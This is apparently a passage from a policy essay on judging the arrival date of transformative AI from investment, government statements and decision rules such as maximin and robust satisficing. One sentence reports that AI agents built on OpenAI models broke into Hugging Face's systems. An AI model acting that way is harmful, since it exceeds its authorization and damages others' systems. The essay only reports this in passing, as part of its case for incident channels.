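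Their model also helps reconcile the spending with the bond market. With a risk aversion of 3, the prospect of further booms raises the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point, because faster growth comes with more uncertainty, which leads people to save as a precaution. Companies could therefore be right to spend a trillion dollars a year without yields moving much.

### Profits without transformation

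The spending makes sense if AI becomes a very large business, which requires much less than transformative AI. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five companies would want about $1,670 billion of equipment after the first boom. They would need to earn back roughly 40% of that each year, 25% to replace what wears out and 15% as a return for investors. That is about $670 billion a year, or about 2% of American GDP. Software that helped office workers and programmers around the world might earn that much without replacing most of them.

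Companies that expected something more radical would have reason to invest far more. Amodei has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million extra workers producing $52 trillion a year, about 22 times the output they expect from the AI sector after 2027. Reaching that level would take roughly three further booms, one more than their most extreme scenario allows. Either the companies don't expect this soon, or they can't build quickly enough to act on it. Chip production and electricity supply limit how fast data centres can grow, which may explain some of the missing spending.

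Competition can inflate spending even when nobody is especially hopeful. If one company is likely to take most of the market, each invests as though it might be the winner, and together they build more than the market can use. Wachter and Wachter test this by treating each company as if it expected to be the sole survivor. The implied productivity multiple is then 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle, so every company still appears to expect a large boom. However, the test assumes each company is investing to earn new profits. A company that buys chips to stop a rival's AI from taking its search or cloud customers is defending profits it already has, and would do so even if it expected AI to improve slowly. Spending could also understate a company's expectations, since a company with a monopoly to protect might build less than the technology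 warrants.

The estimate for Amazon's spending in 2027 relies partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use seven gigawatts of its chips. Amazon's budget therefore partly reflects what those two companies expect, and ministers who have already taken their forecasts into account would be counting the same opinion twice. Investors can also take large budgets as evidence that AI is advancing quickly and bid up the shares, which makes the next round of spending easier to finance.

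The companies may have few better uses for the money. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate that, without AI, American companies' investment in equipment would have been shrinking at the end of 2025. When other projects look poor, companies may invest a great deal in AI with only a modest hope of success.

Investors could also be wrong. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers then needed. Wachter and Wachter accept that the same may be happening with AI, and that their method measures only the boom that managers expect. If customers won't pay for more AI, the companies will write off their investments and some could go bankrupt. Such a crash would not prove that transformative AI was far away, just as the glut of cable did not prove that the internet was unimportant. Investors can lose money on a technology that arrives on time if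 they pay too much for it or if competition drives prices down.

Heavy spending has so many other explanations that it would probably be common whether or not transformative AI was within five years. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 seems generous. It would raise the minister's probability from 20% to 27%, and it is far below the 7.4 that would justify a pause.

Spending also causes AI progress, whatever the motive. A company that builds a data centre out of fear or vanity can still train a more capable model in it. A collapse in investment would therefore be a reason to expect transformative AI later, even if the collapse had nothing to do with the technology's prospects. Forecasts based on growth in computing power generally include this effect already, so ministers who adjust them for it may count it twice.

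## What governments' words and actions say about arrival dates

Some officials can see things that investors and forecasters can't, such as unreleased models and intelligence reports on rival countries. A foreign leader who announces that transformative AI is close may have such information, but she may also be repeating what AI companies told her or using the claim to win an argument about money or power. Her announcement should change ministers' estimates of the arrival date much only if it rests on private information or a judgement she reached independently. Ministers can read the companies' forecasts themselves, and a politician with a motive would make the same announcement whatever she believed.

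### What officials have seen

Ben Buchanan, who was the top AI adviser in Joe Biden's White House, believes transformative AI will probably arrive before the end of the decade, according to Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. Ezra Klein interviewed him in March 2025 for The New York Times' *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, partly because Buchanan had no connection to an AI company.

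He was well placed to have private information, but he may not have needed it to reach his view. In the extract that the forum post *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* reproduces, he defends people who "draw the lines on the graph" and conclude that the technology is coming soon, which anyone can do without private information. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a great deal, but objected in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that Klein had presented its imminent arrival as too certain.

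American officials have since gained more access to AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the center had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. On 2 June, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified benchmark for models' hacking abilities, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Companies can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

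Governments do have private information about AI, but most of it concerns hacking, and much of it is only weeks ahead of what the public will learn. Seeing a model weeks before its release helps officials defend a power grid but does little to show whether transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2031. Secret results could reveal more, especially about Chinese laboratories, but officials also have to interpret them correctly. Jim Mitre, who directs work on global risks at RAND, says many people in national security aren't up to date on where the technology might be going.

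### Von der Leyen's forecast

On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that officials had once thought AI would not approach human reasoning until around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked the Commission for its evidence. The National (2025) reported the group's complaint that the remark relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, all of whom profit from such expectations. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle big tech* (2025) reported that the Commission, in its answer, also named Yoshua Bengio, a leading academic researcher, and cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature. The forecast therefore largely,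 though perhaps not entirely, repeated what the companies had said.

In November 2025 more than 70 scientists sent von der Leyen a letter asking her to retract the remark, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The letter had more than 200 signatures by the 17th. That day, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argued in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the Commission's plans for AI contained the same speculation.

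She also had a political reason to make the claim. A longer quotation in the forum post *President of European Commission expects human-level AI* shows that she went on to argue for a budget that could "respond fast", and a startling forecast helps the case for more freedom to move money around.

None of this shows that she was wrong. "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to score, and Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated recent progress. But ministers who have already read the original learn nothing new from her forecast, even if it is accurate.

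The EU has since delayed part of its AI Act, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it disbelieves its own president. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties concern uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A government could delay them because companies and technical standards weren't ready, whatever it expected of transformative AI.

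### The United States, China and Britain in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The accord is voluntary, and its only statement on legislation is that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

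Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

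The names of these bodies are misleading. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The sudden surge of the term in American documents in autumn 2026 reflects that change of vocabulary and isn't a sign that officials expect machines beyond human ability.

Trump's remarks on AI have been mixed. He had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), but he also called the technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution. In late September he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he said "we have to be careful" but opposed anything that would "control or stifle SI",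 according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

He had agreed to some cooperation with China in September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry described it as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a channel for reporting incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

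The United States and China distrust each other, so their agreement to talk about AI incidents is more surprising than either country forming a committee at home. But a channel for such talks would be worth having even if transformative AI were forty years away, because the danger already exists. Experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Agents built on OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

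The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that US-China talks on AI could also cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of biological weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. On 10 November he said that both sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, as reported in Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

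Bessent said the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi also wanted to keep AI under human control. These commitments are easy to make, and they make equal sense whether transformative AI arrives soon or much later.

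On 16 November, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. But Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that expected the next two years to be decisive would probably want every chip it could get. If Bessent is right, China's restraint is slight evidence that Beijing expects a longer race. However, Beijing may simply not trust an American supplier, and Bessent has an interest in describing China as behind.

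In Britain, Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill aimed at such models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Doubts about transformative AI would explain the missing bill, but a shortage of parliamentary time or a wish to attract American investment would explain it equally well.

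### Why actions reveal so little

In the example with three options, preparing is worthwhile above a 2.5% chance of arrival, and a pause is better only above 65%. A government that accepted those figures would therefore prepare and refuse to pause at 3%, 30% or 60%. The American government is doing roughly this, with tests and auditors but no measures to slow development. Its conduct is consistent with any probability from 5% to 50%, so the ministers can't use it to choose among them.

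Mitre wants the government to prepare for AGI because the consequences would be so large if it came, though he does not predict that it will come soon. Asked how AI would develop over the next five years, he said, "To be honest, I don't know." The paper he co-wrote on AGI and national security gives no estimate of when AGI will arrive.

Buchanan has the opposite combination of views. Klein pressed him on why an administration that expected something so important had kept almost everything voluntary. Buchanan replied that officials need to understand what a policy would do before they adopt it, and that expecting the technology soon is consistent with not having a "14-point plan". He made an exception for limits on chip exports, which he thought were worth imposing early to gain time.

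One reader of the forum post disagreed, arguing that anyone who appreciated the gravity of the situation would take decisive action at once. But an official who puts the chance of arrival at 60% and knows of no measure that would reduce the damage has no useful action to take. Another reader argued that "the government" is too large and diffuse to know or believe any one thing, so a testing agency could be alarmed while the president's office is not.

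Even a firm refusal to slow down AI development is ambiguous evidence of when a government expects transformative AI. A president who thought the warnings were a hoax would refuse, and so might one who thought transformative AI was two years away and was determined to reach it before China.

### Counting one opinion twice

A minister who starts at 20%, or odds of 0.25, moves to 33% after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose that evidence is a statement by the head of an AI company that transformative AI is near, and a foreign leader then says the same. If the leader reached that view separately and her statement also has a likelihood ratio of 2, the calculation is

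0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1

which is a probability of 50%. But if the leader was repeating the company, she would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. Her statement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the answer stays at 33%.

Usually nobody outside knows how much an official has copied. Let c be the probability that the leader simply repeated the company. Suppose that if she judged for herself, she would say "near" with a probability of 0.8 if arrival was near and 0.4 if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio of her statement, once the minister has heard the company, is

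(c + 0.8 × (1 − c)) / (c + 0.4 × (1 − c))

| Chance that the leader repeated the company | Likelihood ratio of her statement | Minister's final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.29 | 39% |
| 90% | 1.04 | 34% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 33% |

The second statement loses most of its effect even if there is only a 50% chance that it was copied. The error grows with each repetition. If the minister counted a third statement in the same way, perhaps from an investor who had listened to the same company, her estimate would reach 67%. That is just above the 65% at which a pause becomes better than preparing, so she could support a $400 billion pause because of one opinion she had heard three times.

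In his introduction to the Buchanan interview, Klein says he had heard that AGI was coming within a couple of years from people who worked in AI laboratories, researchers who followed their work and former White House officials. The researchers were studying the laboratories, and the officials had probably spoken to both groups, so these three sources are less independent than they appear.

### How agreement can spread without new evidence

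In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how a group can reach agreement based on very little information. In their model, people choose one after another, and each sees what earlier people chose but not the evidence they had.

Suppose near and distant arrival are equally likely, and each person has a private clue that is right two times in three. They announce their conclusions in turn, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own clue. If the first two both say "near", the odds in favour are 4 to 1. If the third person's clue points to "far", the odds fall to 2 to 1, so she still says "near". Her announcement doesn't depend on her clue, and neither does anyone's after her, so a hundred people may agree on the basis of two clues.

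In this example, the group settles on the wrong answer 20% of the time, no matter how many people join. If members shared their clues instead of their conclusions, the chance of error would shrink towards zero as the group grew.

Companies, investors and officials can together start such a cascade. Company heads predict early arrival, and investors who believe them pay for data centres. Von der Leyen's staff cite the company heads. RAND then quotes her remark to show that senior politicians take short timelines seriously, and notes that observers widely see large investments in computing as a sign of AI's strategic importance. A company raising money can point to both the politicians and the investments. RAND also examines the underlying arguments and judges it too early to know who is right, but someone who read only its opening would count von der Leyen's remark as evidence separate from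 the company heads' predictions.

Doubt can spread the same way. If one government delays a law because another delayed a similar one, a third may conclude that neither thinks such laws are urgent.

The theory of cascades only partly fits AI, because many forecasters publish their reasons and new test results keep arriving. This information can easily overturn a cascade, since people who know that their agreement rests on a few early clues should change their minds when they see a modest amount of new public evidence. The ministers can protect themselves by asking each official what she has seen and whom she heard it from, and by giving no extra weight to a statement they can trace to a source they have already counted.

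### Government evidence that would deserve real weight

An action is more informative when the people who take it have strong political reasons not to. Suppose Trump, despite his objections to restricting AI development, ordered American companies to stop training their largest models. If the chance of such an order were 10% with transformative AI near and 1% otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 10, and a 20% estimate that transformative AI is near would rise to 71%. The same order would be much less informative from a president who had campaigned for a pause. It would also be less informative after a disastrous hack, which could prompt the order whether or not transformative AI was near. If the hack raised the 1% to 5% and left the 10% unchanged, the estimate would rise to only 33%.

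How much an action costs is weaker evidence of when a government expects transformative AI than whether the action makes sense only on a particular timeline. The new chip restrictions cost American companies sales, so the government is probably sincere about wanting to stay ahead of China, but it would want that in a twenty-year race too. Spending that loses its value if AI comes late is better evidence. If a finance ministry cut popular services to pay for something like the five-year emergency programme, it would show that it took seriously the chance of AI arriving within five years.

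Official test results could be more useful still if the agency published its methods and ran the same tests on successive models. Outsiders could then check the evidence instead of guessing from what officials do. The tests would need to cover abilities that affect the arrival date, such as doing AI research without human help. The American benchmark is classified and measures hacking. If the Super Intelligence Force's report includes new measurements of unreleased models, the ministers should revise their estimate, but if it only quotes company heads, they will learn almost nothing from it. They should take a finding that progress had stalled just as seriously, especially if it comes from a testing agency whose budget depends on public concern about AI.

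## Choosing when no single probability can be defended

The ministers cannot calculate a single expected value from a range of 5% to 50% for arrival by the end of 2031. Some critics think even a range gives guesswork more authority than it deserves. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

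A forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, as a car insurer does, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened. She can also reason from a theory. Scientists estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact from physics and records of thousands of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress or how governments will manage it. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on a chart of the results. Few participants changed their minds, despite spending months trying to persuade one another.

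Track records don't show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show that the other is better. Someone who habitually exaggerates rare dangers could therefore have an excellent record.

This weakens the ministers' range less than it weakens estimates of extinction. Their range is about when transformative AI will arrive, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, because forecasters can build up a relevant record. But they warn that the milestones are often badly defined. For example, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, on a question that defined parity by results in graduate exams.

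They also object that a liberal government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to refuse to restrict AI development and to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They think restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, a reader named Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. He thought that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high.

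Some economists go further and claim that every choice implies a probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Milton Friedman, who thought we could treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. In the example with three options, ministers who minimise expected loss act as if the chance of arrival were below 2.5% if they do nothing, and above 65% if they pause. Sunstein replies that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but that wouldn't make those probabilities reliable. The implied figure may not be anyone's belief, but it is still a useful check. Ministers who do nothing because "nobody knows" should ask whether they would defend a figure below 2.5% in public.

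### When the exact figure makes no difference

Suppose the ministers raise the top of their range from 50% to 60% to give more weight to the AI Futures forecast. The expected losses at the two ends of the new range, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

| | 5% chance of arrival | 60% chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 1,200 |
| Prepare | 90 | 970 |
| Pause | 450 | 1,000 |

Preparing has the lowest expected loss at both ends of the probability range. Each option's expected loss is linear in the probability, so preparing is also best everywhere in between.

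Sunstein calls this situation bounded uncertainty, in which people know the limits but nothing about what lies between them. In one of his examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. A regulator can adopt it without knowing where in that range the benefits will fall.

Preparing would still fail the test that Narayanan and Kapoor propose, because if the risk were negligible, the $10 billion would be lost, apart from any value the staff and laboratories had for other purposes. Most insurance would fail for the same reason. The test makes more sense if it requires only that a policy do little harm when the danger is negligible, and preparing easily meets that requirement.

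Once the range extends below 2.5%, the better option depends on which probability in it is right. If the ministers lower the bottom to 1% to accommodate the sceptics, the expected loss at that end is $20 billion from doing nothing and $26 billion from preparing. Doing nothing is then better by $6 billion at the low end and worse by $230 billion at the high end.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss a permissive rule called Liberal, which accepts any option that is best at some probability in the range. It would allow the ministers to do nothing, because that is best at probabilities between 1% and 2.5%. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the range to a committee whose members each hold one estimate, and object that Liberal lets a single member outvote everyone else. Another rule, Conservative, accepts only an option that is best at every probability in the range, which would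 leave the ministers with no acceptable choice.

Comparing how costly each mistake could be is more helpful. The minister used a range because she wasn't sure which estimate was right. To justify doing nothing, she would have to be almost sure of the lowest one, because a loss of $6 billion is so small beside one of $230 billion.

### Guarding against the worst case

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for people who can't settle on one probability. The table applies five of them to the running example, with losses in billions of dollars. Under each rule, the ministers choose the option with the lowest figure.

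| Rule | Figure to compare | Do nothing | Prepare | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | worst loss | 2,000 | 1,610 | 1,400 |
| Minimax regret | largest regret | 600 | 210 | 400 |
| Hurwicz's rule | average of worst and best losses, equally weighted | 1,000 | 810 | 900 |
| Maxmin expected utility | highest expected loss between 5% and 60% | 1,200 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Robust satisficing | share of that range in which the expected loss exceeds 900 | 27% | 8% | 18% |

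Only maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad, leads to a pause. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose argument Sunstein describes, one option will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely the bullet is, you should take the second option.

The example is persuasive because it meets three conditions that John Rawls set for using the rule. Nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the person choosing cares very little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the rejected option could lead to an outcome she can hardly accept. A pause doesn't meet the second condition, because most governments would care about the extra $390 billion it would cost if the alarm proved false.

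The table also shows that maximin ignores likelihood. If the cost of the pause rose from $400 billion to $600 billion, the pause's worst loss would be $1,600 billion, still slightly below the $1,610 billion from preparing. Ministers who followed the rule would therefore choose the pause even if the chance of arrival were one in a million. They would pay an extra $590 billion in a false alarm to save $10 billion if arrival was real.

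Economists have long complained that only someone with infinite risk aversion would choose this way. Sunstein thinks they are wrong about pure uncertainty, since a person with no probabilities isn't ignoring good odds. He concedes that the complaint has some merit when people know that the probability lies within some range. The ministers know such a range, so his defence doesn't help them much.

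He also objects that a society faces many dangers at once. It might spend so much on eliminating one potential catastrophe of unknown probability that it had nothing left for a very bad event with a 90% chance of happening. He adds that two of the dangers to which Gardiner and the philosopher Jon Elster applied maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

His alternative is to compare how bad the worst cases are and what people lose by avoiding the worse one. In the example, preparing makes the worst case $390 billion better than it would be if people did nothing, and costs only $10 billion in a false alarm. This is close to what Rawls had in mind. Going from preparing to a pause improves the worst case by less than it could waste.

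Another way to protect against very bad results is to set a floor. When experimenters asked people how a society should distribute goods, most chose to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum, and Sunstein thinks a similar approach makes sense for precautions. If the ministers decided that no loss above $1,700 billion was acceptable, they would rule out doing nothing and could then compare preparing with a pause by expected loss. They would have to defend the $1,700 billion figure, but it is easier to debate how much damage a country can survive than to debate a rule that ignores likelihood.

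### Regret and Hurwicz's weight

Minimax regret compares each option's result with the best result available in the same scenario. If arrival is real, a pause gives the best result, $1,400 billion, so the regret is $210 billion for preparing and $600 billion for doing nothing. If it isn't, doing nothing is best, and the regret is $10 billion for preparing and $400 billion for a pause. Preparing has the smallest maximum regret, at $210 billion.

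This rule takes wasted precautions seriously, which maximin doesn't, but the answer depends on which options are on the list. Suppose an official adds a strict ban on advanced AI that costs $900 billion and averts $1,800 billion of damage. Total losses under the ban would be $1,100 billion if arrival was real and $900 billion if it wasn't. The regrets then become:

| | Regret if arrival is real | Regret in a false alarm | Largest regret |
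|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Prepare | 510 | 10 | 510 |
| Pause | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| Ban | 0 | 900 | 900 |

The ministers should now pause, although neither the pause nor the preparation has changed. The ban isn't the best option at any probability between 5% and 60%, and they wouldn't choose it under this rule either. An official who wanted a pause could therefore get one by putting an extreme proposal on the agenda.

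The RAND researchers who recommend measuring regret answer that decision-makers want to avoid looking foolish in hindsight. That describes politicians fairly, but Mogensen and Thorstad think it is much more important to keep irrelevant options from changing the choice. They also doubt that regret is the right measure of a catastrophe. If runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, there would be nothing to regret, but it would still be a catastrophe. The ministers can limit the problem of irrelevant options by listing only options they could carry out. They would then have to agree on whether a ban was feasible, and their answer could change the result.

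The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between pessimism and optimism. The decision-maker picks a weight, a, for the worst case and gives the rest to the best case, so that each option's score is

a × worst loss + (1 − a) × best loss

For preparing, this is a × 1,610 + (1 − a) × 10. Arrival is the worst case under all three options, so the calculation is the same as for an expected loss, with a in place of the probability of arrival. The ministers should therefore do nothing if a is below 2.5%, prepare if it is between 2.5% and 65%, and pause if it is higher.

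Ministers who couldn't defend a probability will find it even harder to defend the rule's weight. A defender of the rule can say that the weight expresses an attitude to danger and not a belief about the date, but then no evidence about AI could show that the chosen degree of pessimism was mistaken, as it could for a probability that was too high.

### Rules for a range of probabilities

Maxmin expected utility ranks options by their expected results at the least favourable probability in the range. Here that probability is 60%, at which preparing has the lowest expected loss, so the ministers should prepare. The rule is less extreme than maximin because it never assumes that arrival is certain.

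However, only the top of the range affects the choice in this example. At 65%, the highest figure in the AI Futures forecast, preparing and pausing tie at $1,050 billion. At 70%, pausing is the better choice because its figure is lower, at $1,100 billion against $1,130 billion for preparing. A single higher forecast could therefore commit the country to a pause, even if every other forecaster had lowered their estimate.

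Mogensen and Thorstad make this objection in general terms. The rule gives too much weight to the most extreme estimates, and so does a version of Hurwicz's rule that averages the expected results at the two ends of the range. Moderate estimates may not affect the answer at all. That does no harm when there are only two outcomes, but real programmes are more complicated. A testing centre that takes three years to build and is out of date after eight is useless to someone who expects AI next year or in twenty years. A rule that uses only the extreme estimates would reject the centre, even though it might be an excellent investment for everyone in between.

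Supporters can reply that the purpose of the rule is caution about the worst credible estimate, and that a well-chosen range already excludes estimates that aren't credible. The decision then depends heavily on the choice of range. The ministers' upper limit was itself a judgement, and that judgement isn't precise enough to distinguish 60% from 70%.

Robust satisficing takes moderate estimates into account. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) defines it as deciding what outcome would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Suppose the ministers would accept an expected loss of up to $900 billion. Doing nothing meets that standard up to a 45% chance of arrival, a pause up to 50% and preparing up to about 56%. Preparing covers 92% of the range from 5% to 60%, more than either alternative.

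Calculating a figure like 92% means giving each percentage point in the range equal weight, which looks very much like using a probability distribution over probabilities. If the ministers had such a distribution, they could average it to get the single probability they were trying to do without. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply, which is that when evidence is poor, the right state of mind may itself be imprecise. In that case, no figure in the range is the true one, and measuring part of the range doesn't assign a probability to anything. They aren't sure that this will persuade people, and they think it fails when the rule is applied to possible futures, since exactly one of those will come true.

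In the running example, the objection has little effect. Each option is acceptable from the bottom of the range up to some limit, and preparing has the highest limit, so it would rank first however the ministers weighted the points in the range. The choice of standard also matters little, because preparing is the only top-ranked option for any acceptable expected loss between $90 billion and $1,000 billion. With a standard from $1,000 billion up to $1,200 billion, preparing and pausing are both acceptable throughout the range, and the ministers would need some other reason to choose between them.

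Mogensen and Thorstad defend choosing an option that is good enough over choosing whichever is best across most of the range. They compare the second rule to an election, in which similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose the ministers know nothing and consider every probability from 0% to 100%. Preparing is best over 62.5% of that range, a pause over 35% and doing nothing over 2.5%. If officials divided preparing into two versions, each slightly better than the other in half the cases, each would be best over about 31% of the range and the pause would come first. A fixed standard avoids this because both versions can be acceptable at the same probability.

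The standard has to be absolute, such as $900 billion. If "good enough" means close to the best available option, as it usually does in RAND's method of robust decision making, the rule's choice again depends on which options are on the list. With an absolute standard, robust satisficing seems to avoid the worst faults of the other rules, though Mogensen and Thorstad draw no firm conclusion and suggest that other voting methods might do better.

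### Doubts about the measures themselves

All these rules treat the effects of preparing and pausing as known, but the ministers may be as unsure of those effects as they are of the arrival date. If preparing averted only $40 billion of damage instead of $400 billion, its loss on arrival would rise from $1,610 billion to $1,970 billion. Its largest regret would then be $570 billion, against $400 billion for a pause. At a 60% probability of arrival, its expected loss would be $1,186 billion, against $1,000 billion for a pause. The pause would therefore be the better choice under both minimax regret and maxmin expected utility.

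But a pause may also achieve less than its supporters hope. If it averted $500 billion instead of $1,000 billion, its expected loss at 60% would be $1,300 billion, worse than either alternative, and maxmin expected utility would again favour preparing, by a narrow margin. A cautious rule favours whichever measure has been questioned least, so the ministers should question the claims for every option equally hard before they apply such a rule.

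### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties contain some version of the precautionary principle, though they seldom mention maximin. The weak form holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to act against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The strong form, as the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* explains, isn't limited to such damage, and it shifts the burden of proof to whoever creates a possible risk, who must show that the activity is safe.

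The weak form is easy to accept but gives the ministers very little guidance. It rules out waiting for proof that transformative AI is coming, but the break-even calculation already implied that. It is equally compatible with spending $10 billion on preparation and with spending $400 billion on a pause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists other questions that such wording leaves open, including how plausible a threat has to be and what counts as a precaution.

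Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the principle can't guide decisions because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. For AI, it seems to require a pause until developers can prove that their systems are safe. But a pause could also do harm, by leaving people to die of diseases that AI might have cured or by letting a less careful country build the technology first. Nobody can prove that it won't, so the principle forbids the pause as well.

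Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form as a rule about who must supply the evidence, under which companies must research the dangers of what they sell. On this reading the principle doesn't paralyse anyone, since the burden falls on a company with a product and not on every possible course of action. This answer works well for a test before release, where a regulator can say what evidence would be enough, but less well for transformative AI as a whole. If the regulator demands proof that nothing will go wrong, no developer can supply it, and the test becomes an indefinite pause whose downsides nobody has weighed.

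Sunstein's narrower alternative is a precautionary principle that would justify aggressive measures when the possible harm is catastrophic and existing knowledge doesn't allow anyone to assign a probability to it. As with maximin, he adds two conditions. The worst case should be much worse without the precaution than with it, and the precaution shouldn't sacrifice very large benefits or create extremely significant losses. Preparing easily meets these conditions, but a $400 billion pause meets them only if the ministers are confident that it would prevent far more damage than preparing would.

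### When the precaution could itself be catastrophic

The losses in the running example are averages, so they don't show what happens if a precaution fails completely. If it averted nothing, the loss on arrival would be $2,010 billion with preparation and $2,400 billion with a pause, compared with $2,000 billion for doing nothing. Doing nothing is then the best option under maximin, which compares options by their worst cases, because a failed precaution adds its own cost to the loss from the disaster. If extinction is possible whatever the ministers do, all three options have the same worst case and maximin doesn't rank one above another.

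Gardiner would avoid such results by counting only realistic threats. Sunstein points out that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic means assigning it a rough probability. The cut-off should also vary with the danger. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price was writing about AI risks, but his point applies equally to a pause that might end in disaster.

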